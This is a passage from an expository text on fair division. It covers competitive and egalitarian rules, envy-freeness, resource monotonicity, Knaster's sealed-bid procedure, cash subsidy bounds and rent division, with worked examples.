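That division is one of many efficient divisions that meet the guarantee. They range from one that gives Ann exactly 0.5 and Bob 0.64 to one that gives Ann 0.64 and Bob exactly 0.5. The two most common rules in the literature for choosing among such divisions are the ones used in the earlier example of the apple lover.

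*Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes* gives each agent a budget of 1 in play money. Prices must be such that the whole bundle ω costs n and the agents' favourite affordable bundles add up to ω. The equal split then costs 1, so each agent can afford it and gets a bundle she likes at least as much. Nobody envies anyone, because each agent could have bought any other agent's bundle.

If more is always better, the result is also efficient. Suppose that another division made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle would cost more than 1, since otherwise she would have bought it. Every other agent's new bundle would cost at least 1, since otherwise that agent could have bought it and had money left to buy more. The new bundles would then cost more than n in total, which is impossible because ω costs only n.

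Flour and butter each cost 1 in the example. Agents with this type of utility spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each commodity, so Ann spends three quarters of hers on flour. The equilibrium has a simple formula: each agent receives a share of every commodity in proportion to the fraction she spends on it. For other preferences, an equilibrium can be hard to compute. There may also be several equilibria that give agents different utilities, and if preferences are not convex, there may be none.

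Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler introduced *egalitarian equivalence* in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (1978). A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is one bundle that every agent finds exactly as good as her own share. The bundle is used only for comparison, and nobody receives it. The most common version of the rule picks an efficient division in which each agent is indifferent between her share and the same fraction λ of the whole resource ω. The equal split shows that λ = 1/n is feasible. Raising λ until no division can match it leads to an efficient division, so λ ends up at 1/n or more, and each agent gets at least the equivalent of her equal split. This works even if preferences are not convex, but the unanimity utility can then be higher than u(ω/n).

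The competitive rule and egalitarian equivalence treat agents with flexible tastes very differently. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which one agent likes all the goods equally and each of the others likes only one good, a different one for each. With four agents and three goods, each good has a price of 4/3 in the competitive equilibrium. The three single-minded agents each buy three quarters of their good, and the flexible agent buys a quarter of every good, which is only his equal split. Under egalitarian equivalence, everyone gets half of the good or goods they like.

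The three single-minded agents could secure the competitive outcome without the fourth agent. If each of the four started with a quarter of everything, the three would jointly hold three quarters of each good, and they could trade so that each got three quarters of her own. Economists say that the competitive outcome is in the *core* from the equal split, meaning that no group could do better for its members by withdrawing with its equal shares. The egalitarian outcome isn't in this core. But unlike the competitive rule, the egalitarian rule makes everyone strictly better off than the equal split whenever the equal split is inefficient, at least when utility is additive.

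Both rules use the agents' reported preferences, and an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose Ann reports that she would spend only 60 percent of her budget on flour instead of her true 75. The competitive rule then gives her 0.706 kilos of flour and 0.348 of butter, worth 0.59 to her instead of 0.57. Bob's utility falls to 0.53, which is still above the 0.5 that the rule guarantees him if he reports truthfully. According to Moulin, any efficient rule that guarantees everyone the equal split lets an agent gain by lying for some preferences in the Arrow–Debreu model.

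### The equal split and no-envy

For cakes with additive values, an envy-free division always gives everyone at least 1/n of the cake by their own valuation. Under general convex preferences, an envy-free division can leave someone worse off than an equal split, even with two agents. Suppose Ann and Bob divide a kilo of flour and a kilo of butter. Ann gets 0.65 kilos of flour and 0.171 of butter, and Bob gets the rest. This division is efficient, and neither envies the other. Ann values her share at 0.466 and Bob's at 0.434, but she values half a kilo of each good at 0.5. The same happens with four agents if there are two copies of Ann, two of Bob and twice as much flour and butter.

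The reverse implication does hold for two agents if more is better. The equal split lies halfway between the two shares. If Ann preferred Bob's share to her own, she would also prefer the equal split to her own, because her preferences are convex. So if her share is at least as good as the equal split, she can't envy Bob.

Part of this argument still holds with three or more agents. The equal split is then a mixture of Ann's share and the average of the other shares, so if Ann likes her share at least as much as the equal split, she doesn't prefer that average to her own share. But she may still envy an agent who got more than the average.

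An example adapted from Moulin shows this for the egalitarian rule. Four agents share 4 kilos of apples and 4 kilos of berries. A kilo of apples and a kilo of berries are worth 5 and 1 to Ann, 3 and 2 to Bob, 2 and 3 to Cem, and 1 and 5 to Dora. The egalitarian rule gives Ann 1.67 kilos of apples and Bob 2.33, and gives Dora 1.67 kilos of berries and Cem 2.33. All four are as well off as they would be with 35 percent of everything, compared with 25 percent in the equal split. But Ann envies Bob, because he gets more apples than she does, even though she likes apples more. This happens because the rule equalizes the value of each agent's share as a fraction of what the whole resource is worth to them, which is 24 for Ann and 20 for Bob. Ann's 1.67 kilos of apples are worth 35 percent of the whole to her, but would be worth a quarter of it to Bob. The competitive rule gives each agent 2 kilos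 of their favourite fruit.

| If more is better and preferences are | Two agents | Three or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| convex | the equal-split bound implies no-envy, but not the reverse | neither implies the other |
| linear (additive utility) | the two are equivalent | no-envy implies the equal-split bound, but not the reverse |

No-envy also requires that people with the same tastes get equally good shares, whereas the equal-split bound allows one to do better than another as long as each does at least as well as under the equal split.

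### When the resource grows

The common resource may change after the agents have agreed on a rule. A rule is *resource monotonic* if nobody ends up worse off when there is more to divide. One reason to want this is solidarity, since the new resources belong to everyone equally. It also improves incentives, because someone who expects to lose from a discovery may keep quiet about it, much as farmers sometimes burn part of a harvest to keep prices up.

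The equal split itself is resource monotonic if more is better, because ω/n grows with ω. But Moulin and Thomson (1988), in *Can everyone benefit from growth?*, proved that no rule can satisfy all three of these requirements:

- the division is always efficient
- an increase in the total resource benefits all agents, or at least harms none
- every agent is at least as well off as with the equal split

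Suppose Ann and Bob each mix a different shade of green paint. A batch of Ann's shade takes 1 litre of yellow and 2 litres of blue, and a batch of Bob's takes 2 litres of yellow and 1 of blue. Each wants to make as much of their own shade as possible and has no use for leftover paint. Together they own 3 litres of yellow and 3 of blue, so the equal split would give each person 1.5 litres of yellow and 1.5 of blue, enough for 0.75 batches.

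Under any efficient rule, at least one of them makes a full batch. If both made less, they would use less than 3 litres of each colour, and the leftovers would let both make more. Suppose Ann makes a full batch, and then 3 more litres of yellow turn up. Bob's equal split now contains 3 litres of yellow and 1.5 of blue, enough for 1.5 batches. The rule has to give him at least that much, which uses 1.5 litres of blue. The remaining 1.5 litres of blue make only 0.75 batches of Ann's shade, so the extra paint leaves her at least a quarter of a batch worse off. If Bob makes the full batch instead, 3 more litres of blue hurt him in the same way.

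Ann loses because she no longer has anything Bob wants. Before the discovery, an equal split left Ann with spare yellow paint and Bob with spare blue, and swapping half a litre of yellow for half a litre of blue let each of them make a batch. Now Bob has all the yellow he needs and a use for all of his blue, so he has no reason to trade.

Any two of the three requirements (efficiency, resource monotonicity and the equal-split guarantee) are compatible. The equal split satisfies all of them except efficiency. Giving all the goods to the first agent in a fixed order is efficient and resource monotonic. The competitive rule and the egalitarian rule are efficient and guarantee each agent at least the equal split.

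Moulin and Thomson also found a conflict that doesn't involve the equal split. Efficiency and resource monotonicity together rule out the modest requirement that no agent get more of every commodity than another.

### Ways around the conflict

Thomson reports that promising less does not help, even if the rule only has to make everyone as well off as they would be with some tiny fixed percentage of the whole. To adapt the paint example to a promise of 10 percent, suppose a batch of Ann's shade takes 1 litre of yellow and 10 of blue, a batch of Bob's takes 10 of yellow and 1 of blue, and there are 11 litres of each colour. Again, one of them makes a full batch, say Ann. If the stock of yellow rises to 110 litres, a tenth of everything is 11 litres of yellow and 1.1 of blue, enough for Bob to make 1.1 batches. Giving him the 1.1 litres of blue he needs leaves Ann with 9.9, enough for only 0.99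 batches. The same argument works for any smaller percentage if the recipes are lopsided enough.

Weakening the other requirements doesn't help much either. Thomson describes a result of François Maniquet and Yves Sprumont in which a rule must allow the equal split only when that split is efficient, and must then also allow any other division that everybody finds equally good. No efficient, resource monotonic rule meets even this requirement. A much weaker version of monotonicity lets an agent become worse off after growth, as long as the agent doesn't receive less of every commodity. John Geanakoplos and Barry Nalebuff proved that no efficient and envy-free rule satisfies it, and Moulin proved the same for efficient rules that promise everybody any fixed percentage of the whole.

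A rule can satisfy efficiency and resource monotonicity if it gives up the equal-split guarantee. The egalitarian rule compares shares with fractions of ω, so its measure changes when ω does. If it instead used multiples of a fixed bundle, such as one litre of each colour, nobody would lose when the resource grew, because every earlier division would still be possible and the common multiple couldn't fall. In the original paint example, Ann and Bob would each make one batch before and after the extra yellow arrives. Bob would make 1.5 batches with half of the paint, so this rule would leave him worse off than an equal split.

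The most productive reply has been to look at which preferences cause the trouble. The paint example relies on recipes in which one colour can't replace the other at all. Thomson points out that the competitive rule is resource monotonic if nobody buys less of a commodity when their budget grows and the commodities are *gross substitutes*, meaning that raising the price of one never reduces the demand for another. Ann's and Bob's tastes for flour and butter satisfy both conditions.

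Linear preferences, under which an agent is always willing to exchange two commodities at the same rate, allow the most substitution. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that the competitive rule is resource monotonic for these preferences, so all three requirements are compatible. The egalitarian rule is not resource monotonic when there are three or more agents. Suppose Ann and two other heirs share three goods, and each heir values a different good at 3 and the other two at 1. Both rules give each heir her favourite. Then a fourth good turns up, which is worth nothing to Ann and 4 to each of the others. The competitive rule leaves Ann with her favourite and splits the new good between the other two. If the egalitarian rule did the same, each of the other two would have only 5/9 of her total value for all the goods, while Ann would have 3/5 of hers. To equalise these fractions, the rule takes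 about 7 percent of Ann's favourite and gives it to the other two, so the new good leaves her worse off.

Similar results hold for cakes. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, show that the classical cake-cutting procedures are not resource monotonic. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a 5-kilometre riverbank by divide and choose. Alice's values rise towards the east, so she cuts at kilometre 3. Bob takes the eastern part, which is worth 7.5 to him because he likes the land around kilometre 3.5. If another kilometre is added in the east, Alice's halfway point moves to about 3.65, and the cut splits the land that Bob likes. His better piece is now worth only 6.1. This is still more than half of the whole by his own measure, but he would be better off if the land had not been added.

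The rule that maximises the product of the agents' values is resource monotonic, efficient and envy-free, and it guarantees each of the n agents at least one nth of their value for the whole. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that it coincides with a suitable version of the competitive rule. They also find that, among the rules that maximise a sum of some increasing function of the agents' values, only this one is resource monotonic and guarantees everyone that share.

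These positive results depend on the resource being desirable. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that the conflict returns when three or more agents with additive disutilities divide two or more chores, and no efficient rule satisfies both the equal-split promise and resource monotonicity. For chores, the equal-split promise is that nobody suffers more than they would from doing one nth of every chore, and resource monotonicity requires that nobody be worse off when there are fewer chores. The competitive rule also no longer gives a unique outcome, and with ten agents and nine chores there can be 511 competitive outcomes.

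The companion paper *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) covers cases like the end of a partnership, where there are both assets and debts to share. If some division leaves everyone better off than with nothing, the competitive rule determines each agent's utility uniquely and is resource monotonic, as it is for goods alone. If the debts are too large for that, the problems with chores reappear.

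## Indivisible goods with cash: Knaster's procedure and the one-nth share

Unlike flour or butter, a house can't be divided into equal parts. Suppose Ann and Bob inherit one that is worth 300 to her and 240 to him, in thousands of euros. Without money, one of them gets the house and the other gets nothing. If Ann takes the house and pays Bob 135, she ends up with 165 and he with 135, so each gets more than half of what the house is worth to them. Any payment from 120 to 150 gives both at least half. This only works if Ann gets the house. If Bob took it, he would have to pay her 150, which would leave him with 90, less than the 120 he needs.

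### The model

In the general model, n agents own several indivisible goods. Their values for the goods are additive and measured in money, and their utility is quasi-linear. A division assigns each good to one agent and adds cash transfers among the agents that sum to zero. The model assumes that every agent can raise any cash she must pay.

As the first section showed, Ann's unanimity utility is then v(A)/n, where v(A) is her value for all the goods. Every partition of the goods can reach this level with the right transfers. Suppose that all n agents have her values v. Whoever gets the set S also gets a transfer of v(A)/n − v(S), which is negative if S is worth more than v(A)/n. These transfers add up to zero, because the values of the n shares add up to v(A).

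For example, suppose three people each value a house at 300 and a painting at 30. One of them can take both goods and pay 110 to each of the others. Or one can take the house, another can take the painting, and the person with the house can pay 80 to the person with the painting and 110 to the person with nothing. Everyone ends up with 110 in both cases.

This level is still feasible for everyone when values differ. If each good goes to the agent who values it most, total welfare is the sum of the highest values. Each agent's guarantee is 1/n of her total value for the goods, so the guarantees add up to the sum of the goods' average values. The highest value for each good is at least the average, so total welfare covers all the guarantees, and cash transfers can give each agent at least hers.

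### Knaster's procedure

Steinhaus reported in the 1940s on a procedure by Knaster that produces such a division from sealed bids:

1. Each heir writes down a bid for every good without seeing the other bids.
2. Each good goes to the highest bidder.
3. Each heir has a claim to 1/n of the sum of her own bids. If her goods are worth more than her claim at her own bids, she pays the difference into a pot. If they are worth less, she takes the difference out.
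4. The heirs share what remains in the pot equally.

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cem inherit a house and a painting, and that they bid their true values:

| | Ann | Bob | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the house | **300** | 240 | 210 |
| Value of the painting | 30 | 60 | **90** |
| Value of both | 330 | 300 | 300 |
| Guaranteed third | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Goods received | house | none | painting |
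| Payment into (−) or out of (+) the pot | −190 | +100 | +10 |
| Equal part of the remaining 80 | +26⅔ | +26⅔ | +26⅔ |
| Total cash | −163⅓ | +126⅔ | +36⅔ |
| Final welfare | 136⅔ | 126⅔ | 126⅔ |

The remaining 80 is the surplus. Each good contributes its highest bid minus its average bid, which is 50 for the house and 30 for the painting. If two heirs bid differently on even one good, the surplus is positive and Knaster's procedure gives every heir more than their 1/n guarantee. Disagreement also makes this possible with cakes, but the cake has to be cut in the right way.

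### Selling the goods one at a time

According to Bogomolnaia and Moulin, theorists of fair division paid almost no attention to cash compensation for four decades. The exception they mention is Steinhaus's discussion of a simpler procedure, in which the heirs bid for each good separately and the highest bidder pays 1/n of her bid to each of the others. Some joint ventures have a similar rule for two partners, called a Texas shoot-out clause, in which both submit sealed bids and the higher bidder buys the company at the price she bid.

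In the example, Ann wins the house and pays 100 each to Bob and Cem, and Cem wins the painting and pays 30 each to Ann and Bob. All three end up with 130 because a truthful winner who bids b pays (n − 1)/n of it to the others and is left with b/n, the same amount each of them receives. Everyone therefore gets 1/n of the highest possible total, which is 390 here.

The auction equalizes the heirs' final welfare, while Knaster's procedure equalizes their gains over the guarantee. Under the auction, Ann gains 20 over her guarantee and the others gain 30 each, while an heir who values every good more than the others do would gain nothing.

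However, Knaster's procedure can cause envy. If the three heirs inherit only the house, their claims are 100, 80 and 70, and the surplus is 50. Bob receives 96⅔ in cash and Cem receives 86⅔, so Cem envies Bob, who got more money only because he bid more for a house he didn't get. The auction pays both of them 100. A truthful bidder in the auction never envies anyone, because she values the goods another agent won at no more than that agent's bids, and all the shares are worth the same when goods are valued at the winning bids.

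The 1/n guarantee doesn't depend on selling the goods separately. If the heirs auction the house and the painting as a single lot, Ann wins with a bid of 330, pays 110 to each of the others, and everyone has 110. But this wastes 60, because the painting goes to the person who values it least. (When some goods are worth more together than separately, selling them one at a time has serious problems of its own, which a later section covers.)

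### Why only truthful bids are safe

Suppose Ann values a good at v and bids b for it in the good-by-good auction. If she wins, she keeps v − (n − 1)b/n. If she loses, she receives 1/n of the winning bid, which may be barely more than b/n. Bidding v therefore guarantees her at least v/n. If she bids more than v, she may win and keep less than v/n. If she bids less than v, she may lose to a bid just above hers and receive less than v/n. So only the truthful bid guarantees her v/n. Because the auction treats the goods separately, bidding truthfully on each one guarantees her 1/n of her value for all of them.

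Truthful bidding is also the only way for Ann to guarantee her one-nth share in Knaster's procedure. In the worst case, the others bid almost exactly what she bids, leaving almost no surplus. She then overpays for any good she overbid on, and she loses any good she underbid on and gets too little compensation for it.

An heir who knows the other bids can gain by lying. Suppose Ann learns that nobody else will bid more than 240 for the house and lowers her bid from 300 to 255. Under Knaster's procedure she still gets the house but pays 143⅓ instead of 163⅓. Bob and Cem each lose 10, but both still get more than their guaranteed 100. In the good-by-good auction, the same lie would save her 30.

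Knaster's procedure also gives losing bidders a reason to lie, because their claims depend on their own bids. If Bob knows that Ann will bid 300, he can raise his bid for the house from 240 to 285 and receive 10 more. He would gain nothing by doing this in the auction, because the payments there depend only on the winning bid.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin point out that such strategies are unsafe because the information behind them may be wrong. If Ann bids only 280, Bob wins a house worth 240 to him but has to compensate the others as if it were worth 285. He ends up with about 89, whereas truthful bids would have guaranteed him 100.

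### How much cash the heirs need

Under Knaster's procedure, Ann needs 163⅓ in cash to keep the house, and she may be unable to raise that much. If the heirs only want everyone to get at least a third, Ann can keep the house and pay 100 to Bob and 10 to Cem. No other way of assigning the two goods requires less than 110 in payments.

Computer scientists have studied how much cash is enough in the worst case. They usually assume that a sponsor pays a *subsidy* to each agent whose goods are worth less than her 1/n share, and they scale the values so that no good is worth more than 1 to anyone. In the example, a value of 300 would become 1.

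Suppose there are k identical goods, each worth 1 to everyone. Each of the n agents is guaranteed k/n, and at least n − k agents get no good, so the sponsor has to pay at least k(n − k)/n. If n is even, this bound is largest at k = n/2, when half the agents get no good and need 1/2 each, for a total of n/4. If n is odd, it is largest at k = (n − 1)/2, where it equals (n² − 1)/(4n). With three heirs, that is 2/3.

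Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2023), in *One Quarter Each (on Average) Ensures Proportionality*, proved that a total subsidy of n/4 is always enough. They lay the goods out in a row and run a moving knife over them, which cuts at most n − 1 goods. They then give each cut good in full to one of the agents who would have shared it. They compare two ways of doing this, whose subsidies add up to at most n/2, so the smaller subsidy is at most n/4.

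Wu, Xue and Zhou (2025), in *Revisiting Proportional Allocation with Subsidy*, closed the remaining gap for odd n with a simpler method:

1. Replace the goods with ranks. To each agent, rank 1 is worth as much as her favourite good, rank 2 as much as her second favourite, and so on. This doesn't change anyone's total.
2. Deal the ranks into n piles like cards, in order. To every agent, any two piles differ by at most 1, because each later card in a pile is worth no more than the card that any other pile received one round earlier. Only the first card, worth at most 1, can put a pile ahead.
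3. Assign the piles one by one. Each goes to the remaining agent for whom it falls least short of her 1/n share, or exceeds it by the most.
4. Let Dora be the agent who gets the last pile. She was available every time, so nobody needs more cash with their pile than Dora would have needed with it. The total subsidy is therefore at most the sum of the shortfalls of all n piles by Dora's measure.
5. To Dora, the piles are worth exactly her 1/n share on average. Suppose that f of them fall short of it, the worst by h. The shortfalls then add up to at most f·h. The other n − f piles exceed the average by at most 1 − h each, and the excesses add up to the same amount as the shortfalls, so the shortfalls also add up to at most (n − f)(1 − h). One of these two limits rises with h and the other falls. They meet at f(n − f)/n, so the subsidy can't be higher than that. This is the same formula as for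 k identical goods, with the same maximum.
6. The agents now pick real goods in the order of the ranks. Whoever holds rank k picks when only k − 1 goods are gone, so at least one of her k favourite goods is left. Everyone therefore gets goods worth at least as much as her pile.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of goods. If ten heirs share a thousand items and no item is worth more than €1,000 to anyone, €2,500 in cash is always enough.

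The heirs also don't need a sponsor. By Dora's values, the piles' excesses over her 1/n share and shortfalls below it cancel out. Every other agent values her own pile at least as highly, relative to her 1/n share, as Dora values that pile relative to hers. The agents' excesses therefore cover their shortfalls, so those with more than their share can pay those with less.

Using less cash can reduce total welfare, however. Suppose Ann values each of 100 books at 1 and Bob values each at 0.9. If they split the books equally, each gets half the total value by their own measure without a payment, but total welfare is only 95. To reach the maximum of 100, Ann has to take all the books, and she then has to pay Bob at least 45 to give him his fair share.

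Narayan, Suzuki and Vetta (2021), in *Two Birds With One Stone*, found a similar conflict for envy-free divisions. For any fixed fraction above 1/n, there are cases in which achieving that fraction of the maximum total value requires transfers that grow in proportion to the number of goods.

### How much cash no-envy takes

Removing envy costs a sponsor much more than guaranteeing everyone a one-nth share. Suppose n agents share a single good that each values at 1. The sponsor can bring everyone up to 1/n by paying 1/n to each of the n − 1 agents who don't get the good, which is less than 1 in total. But to stop them envying the agent who got it, the sponsor has to pay each of them 1, or n − 1 in total.

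Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah showed in 2019 that a total subsidy of (n − 1) times the number of goods is always enough to remove envy, and conjectured that n − 1 is enough. Brustle, Dippel and colleagues (2019), in *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy*, proved the conjecture and showed that no agent needs more than 1.

Halpern and Shah proved that payments can remove envy from a division only if no reassignment of the same bundles among the agents would raise the total value. Payments fail, for example, if Bob has the house, Cem the painting and Ann nothing. Ann envies Bob unless she gets at least 300 more in cash than he does, but Bob envies her if the difference is more than 240. By contrast, a sponsor can bring everyone up to 1/n from any division by paying each agent what she lacks.

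If Ann gets the house and Cem the painting, payments can remove envy. Bob needs 240 to stop envying Ann. Cem values the painting at 90, so he needs 150 to stop envying Bob. The sponsor therefore pays 390, compared with 110 for the 1/n guarantee.

Most of this difference disappears if the heirs pay each other. Narayan and colleagues point out that subtracting the average subsidy from everyone's payment makes the payments add up to zero, and envy doesn't change because everyone loses the same amount. The average here is 130, so Ann pays 130, Bob receives 110 and Cem receives 20. Removing envy then takes only 20 more in payments than the 1/n guarantee.

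In general, Brustle and colleagues' subsidies all lie between 0 and 1. The calculation in step 5 above applies to any n numbers in a range of length 1, so at most n/4 changes hands after subtracting the average. With additive values, an envy-free division gives everyone at least a 1/n share, and guaranteeing that share can require n/4 when n is even. So when n is even and the heirs pay each other, the worst-case amount is the same for envy-freeness as for the 1/n share.

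The low subsidy needed for the 1/n guarantee also depends on leaving the subsidy itself out of the agents' shares. Suppose three heirs all value a house at 300, and a sponsor gives 100 to each of the two who don't get it. If the sponsor's 200 counts as common property, each heir is entitled to a third of 500, so 100 is no longer enough. The two heirs then need 300 each, the same as for no-envy. Garg, Sharma and Wu (2026), in *Tight Subsidy Bounds for Weighted Proportional Allocation of Mixed Manna*, note that under this definition the worst-case subsidy is n − 1 for goods and equal claims.

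The main result of that paper concerns unequal claims, such as when a will leaves half of an estate to Ann and a quarter each to Bob and Cem. Knaster's procedure needs only a small change, in which each heir claims her own fraction of her total bids instead of 1/n. Finding how much cash the sponsor needs was harder. Earlier work had lowered the bound from (n − 1)/2 to n/3 − 1/6, and Garg and colleagues proved that the bound for equal claims holds for any claims. Their proof uses a theorem that Knaster published with Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz in 1929.

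Wu, Xue and Zhou's bound also holds for any mixture of goods and chores, including items that some agents like and others dislike, as long as every agent values each item between −1 and 1. Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores*, proved that a subsidy of at most 1 per agent is also enough to remove envy in these cases.

All of these bounds require additive values. For general values, where an extra good never lowers a bundle's value, the best earlier bounds on the subsidy needed to remove envy grew with the square of the number of agents. *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations* (Dupré la Tour, 2026) gave the first bound that grows more slowly for every number of agents.

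## One object per person with cash: the identical-preferences lower bound

Knaster's procedure relies on additive values and quasi-linear utility, but neither is necessary if each person gets exactly one object. Each person then only needs to know which combinations of object and cash she finds equally good.

### The model

A group of n agents shares n objects and an amount of money M. Each agent gets one object and an amount of cash, which can be negative. M is negative if the group owes money, as flatmates do when they divide the rooms and the rent. If there are fewer objects than agents, economists add empty objects, which stand for getting no object.

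Each agent ranks combinations of an object and an amount of cash. The ranking is continuous, more cash is always better, and for any two objects, some amount of cash can make up for getting one instead of the other. Utility doesn't have to be quasi-linear, so the compensation an agent wants for a worse object may depend on how much money she has.

The model also covers NIMBY ("not in my backyard") problems, in which towns must decide which of them will host a prison or a nuclear waste site. Yengin (2013), in *Population Monotonic and Strategy-proof Mechanisms Respecting Welfare Lower Bounds*, assumes that every town benefits equally from the facility, while only the host bears a private cost. One town gets the facility, the others get empty objects, and cash transfers divide the cost among the towns.

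### The benchmark

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem rent a flat with a large, a medium and a small room for 1,500 euros a month. Ann has a budget of 1,000 euros a month. She likes the large room with 400 left over after rent as much as the medium room with 500 left over or the small room with 600, and the same is true of any amounts in the ratio 4:5:6.

Rents of 600, 500 and 400 would therefore make Ann indifferent among the three rooms, and they add up to 1,500. No other rents do both, because any others that left her indifferent would be all higher or all lower, which would change the total. The welfare she gets from any room at the rent on her list is her *identical-preferences lower bound*. Yengin credits the idea to Moulin's *Fair division under joint ownership* (1990).

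If the rent for the flat rose to 1,800, Ann's list would be 680, 600 and 520. She would pay only 160 more for the large room than for the small one, because she would have less money left and each euro would matter more to her. With quasi-linear utility, the difference would stay at 200.

However the rent is divided, at least one room costs at least as much as on Ann's list, because both sets of prices add up to the same total. If all three flatmates had her preferences, whoever got that room would have no more utility than Ann's bound. The bound is therefore her unanimity utility, and no guarantee can exceed it.

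Like other guarantees, the bound doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's. To check it, the notary only has to compare Ann's rent with the rent for the same room on Ann's list. If she has the small room, her rent can be at most 400.

### Why no-envy is enough

Every envy-free division meets the bound for every agent. The proof takes four steps:

1. The cash amounts in the actual division and those on Ann's list both add up to M. So at least one object comes with as much cash as on her list, or more.
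2. Ann likes that object with its actual cash at least as much as with the cash on her list.
3. She envies nobody, so she likes her own share at least as much as that object with its actual cash.
4. She is indifferent among all the entries on her list, so her own share is at least as good as any of them.

For example, if the flatmates set rents of 650, 480 and 370, the medium room costs 20 less than on Ann's list, so it is better than her bound. If she envies nobody, she likes her own room at its rent at least as much as the medium room at 480, so she does better than her bound.

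It remains to show that envy-free divisions exist. According to Thomson, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved this in 1983 for agents who can't contribute money, under a condition that ensures there is enough cash to compensate whoever gets a less popular object. Eric Maskin used a different method in 1987. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Criteria of Justice* (Alkan, Demange and Gale, 1991) gives an elementary proof for a large enough budget, such as a fund for compensating people who take on unpleasant tasks. It also shows that if agents can pay any amount, the assumptions of the model above guarantee an envy-free division, however much money there is.

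By these results, the bound is feasible for any preferences in the model, so it is the only tight guarantee. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call it the only fair share that fits ordinal preferences in this setting. The other candidates aren't defined here, because nobody can receive one nth of each room and, as the first section showed, the proportional share has no meaning for ordinal preferences.

When people can pay any amount, the results can be odd. If two flatmates share a rent of 100 and both would pay 150 more for the large room than for the windowless one, the only envy-free rents are 125 and −25, so the person in the windowless room is paid to live there.

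### With quasi-linear utility, the bound is an average

Suppose Ann's utility is quasi-linear and she values object a at v(a). On her list, v(a) plus the cash that comes with a is the same number c for every object. Summing over all n objects shows that n·c equals the total of her values plus the money M, so her bound c is the average value of the objects to her plus M/n. If M = 0, this is the same number as in Knaster's procedure.

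Showing that this is feasible requires a different argument, because one agent may value several objects more than anyone else does but can only have one. If we arrange the agents and objects in a circle and rotate the objects through all n positions, each agent gets each object exactly once. Each agent's value, averaged over the n positions, is therefore her average value for the objects. So at least one position produces a total value at least as high as the sum of those averages, and cash transfers can then bring everyone up to their bound.

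The egalitarian rule, which always guarantees the equal split of ordinary commodities, can violate the bound here. Suppose three flatmates must each do one of three chores. Ann dislikes cooking, Bob dislikes cleaning and Cem dislikes shopping. Each values the chore they dislike at 0 and the other two at 3, so everyone's bound is 2. Everyone can get 3 if nobody does the chore they dislike. But the egalitarian rule gives each person a share they find exactly as good as the same combination of one chore and some cash. If that chore is cooking, Ann gets 1 and the others get 4 each, because they like cooking more than she does. If it is cleaning or shopping, Bob or Cem gets 1 instead.

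If there are more objects than agents, an efficient and envy-free division can fail to meet the bound. Suppose Ann values two rooms at 10 each and a third at 0. Bob values the third room at 30, one of Ann's favourites at 10 and the other at 0. If they both had Ann's preferences, each could have a room worth 10, so her bound is 10. Efficiency requires giving Bob the third room and Ann one of her favourites. If she pays him 5, neither envies the other, but she is left with only 5. Thomson notes that an envy-free division still meets a weaker bound that counts only the objects the agents receive. For Ann, this weaker bound is 5.

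### A single object

When n agents share one object and no other money, each agent's bound is 1/n of her value for the object. If three heirs inherit a painting worth 90 to Ann, 60 to Bob and 30 to Cem, their bounds are 30, 20 and 10.

In an envy-free division, Ann gets the painting and pays the same amount t to each of the others. If t were below 20, Bob would envy her, because he would rather have the painting and pay 2t than receive t. If t were above 30, Ann would envy Bob. Any t from 20 to 30 is envy-free. With t = 30, all three end up with 30. With t = 20, Ann has 50 and the others have 20 each.

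Meeting the bound is a weaker requirement than no-envy. For example, Bob could take the painting and pay 30 to Ann and 10 to Cem, which leaves him with 20. Everyone then has exactly their bound, but Ann and Bob envy each other, and the painting is with the wrong person. An allocation can meet the bound and still leave envy only when there are three or more agents. With two, if Ann's object comes with at least the cash on her list for it, the other object must come with no more than the cash she lists for that one, so she can't envy the other agent.

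### How much an heir can get at most

The notary may also want to promise a ceiling. If Cem's ceiling is 20, the others know that he can't end up with more than 20, whatever happens. Bogomolnaia and Moulin find all the ceilings that can accompany the floor of x/n, where x is an agent's value for the object. (A later section covers the general theory of such pairs.)

A ceiling g(x) is feasible if the n ceilings always add up to at least the highest value, since the heirs have to share all of it. It is tight if it can't be lowered for any value without becoming infeasible. Suppose that values can range from 0 to H. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that the tight ceilings are exactly those of the form

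g(x) = p/n + max(x − p, 0),

where p is a number from 0 to H. The proof is short:

1. These ceilings are feasible. Together, n agents have ceilings of at least p, and if the highest value exceeds p, the agent who has that value adds the difference.
2. Now take any tight ceiling g and let p be n·g(0), so that an agent who doesn't want the object gets at most p/n. A tight ceiling never falls as x rises, so g(x) is at least p/n for everyone.
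3. Suppose that one agent values the object at x and the others at 0. The ceilings must add up to at least x, so g(x) is at least x − (n − 1)p/n, which equals p/n + (x − p).
4. So g is at least as high as the ceiling in the formula. Since that ceiling is feasible and g can't be lowered, the two are the same.

If p were negative, the ceilings would be infeasible when nobody wants the object. If p were above H, a ceiling of H/n for everyone would be lower and still feasible.

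The table shows the three heirs' floors and ceilings if no one could value the painting at more than 120:

| | Ann | Bob | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the painting | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Floor | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Ceiling if p = 0 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Ceiling if p = 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Ceiling if p = 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The number p works like a reference price. An heir who values the painting at exactly p always gets p/n, as if the heirs had sold it for p and split the money. An heir who values it less gets at most p/n, and one who values it more may also keep the difference between her value and p. Bogomolnaia and Moulin suggest setting p to an estimate of the market price. With p = 60, the ceilings in the table add up to exactly the 90 there is to share, so Ann must get 50 and the others 20 each.

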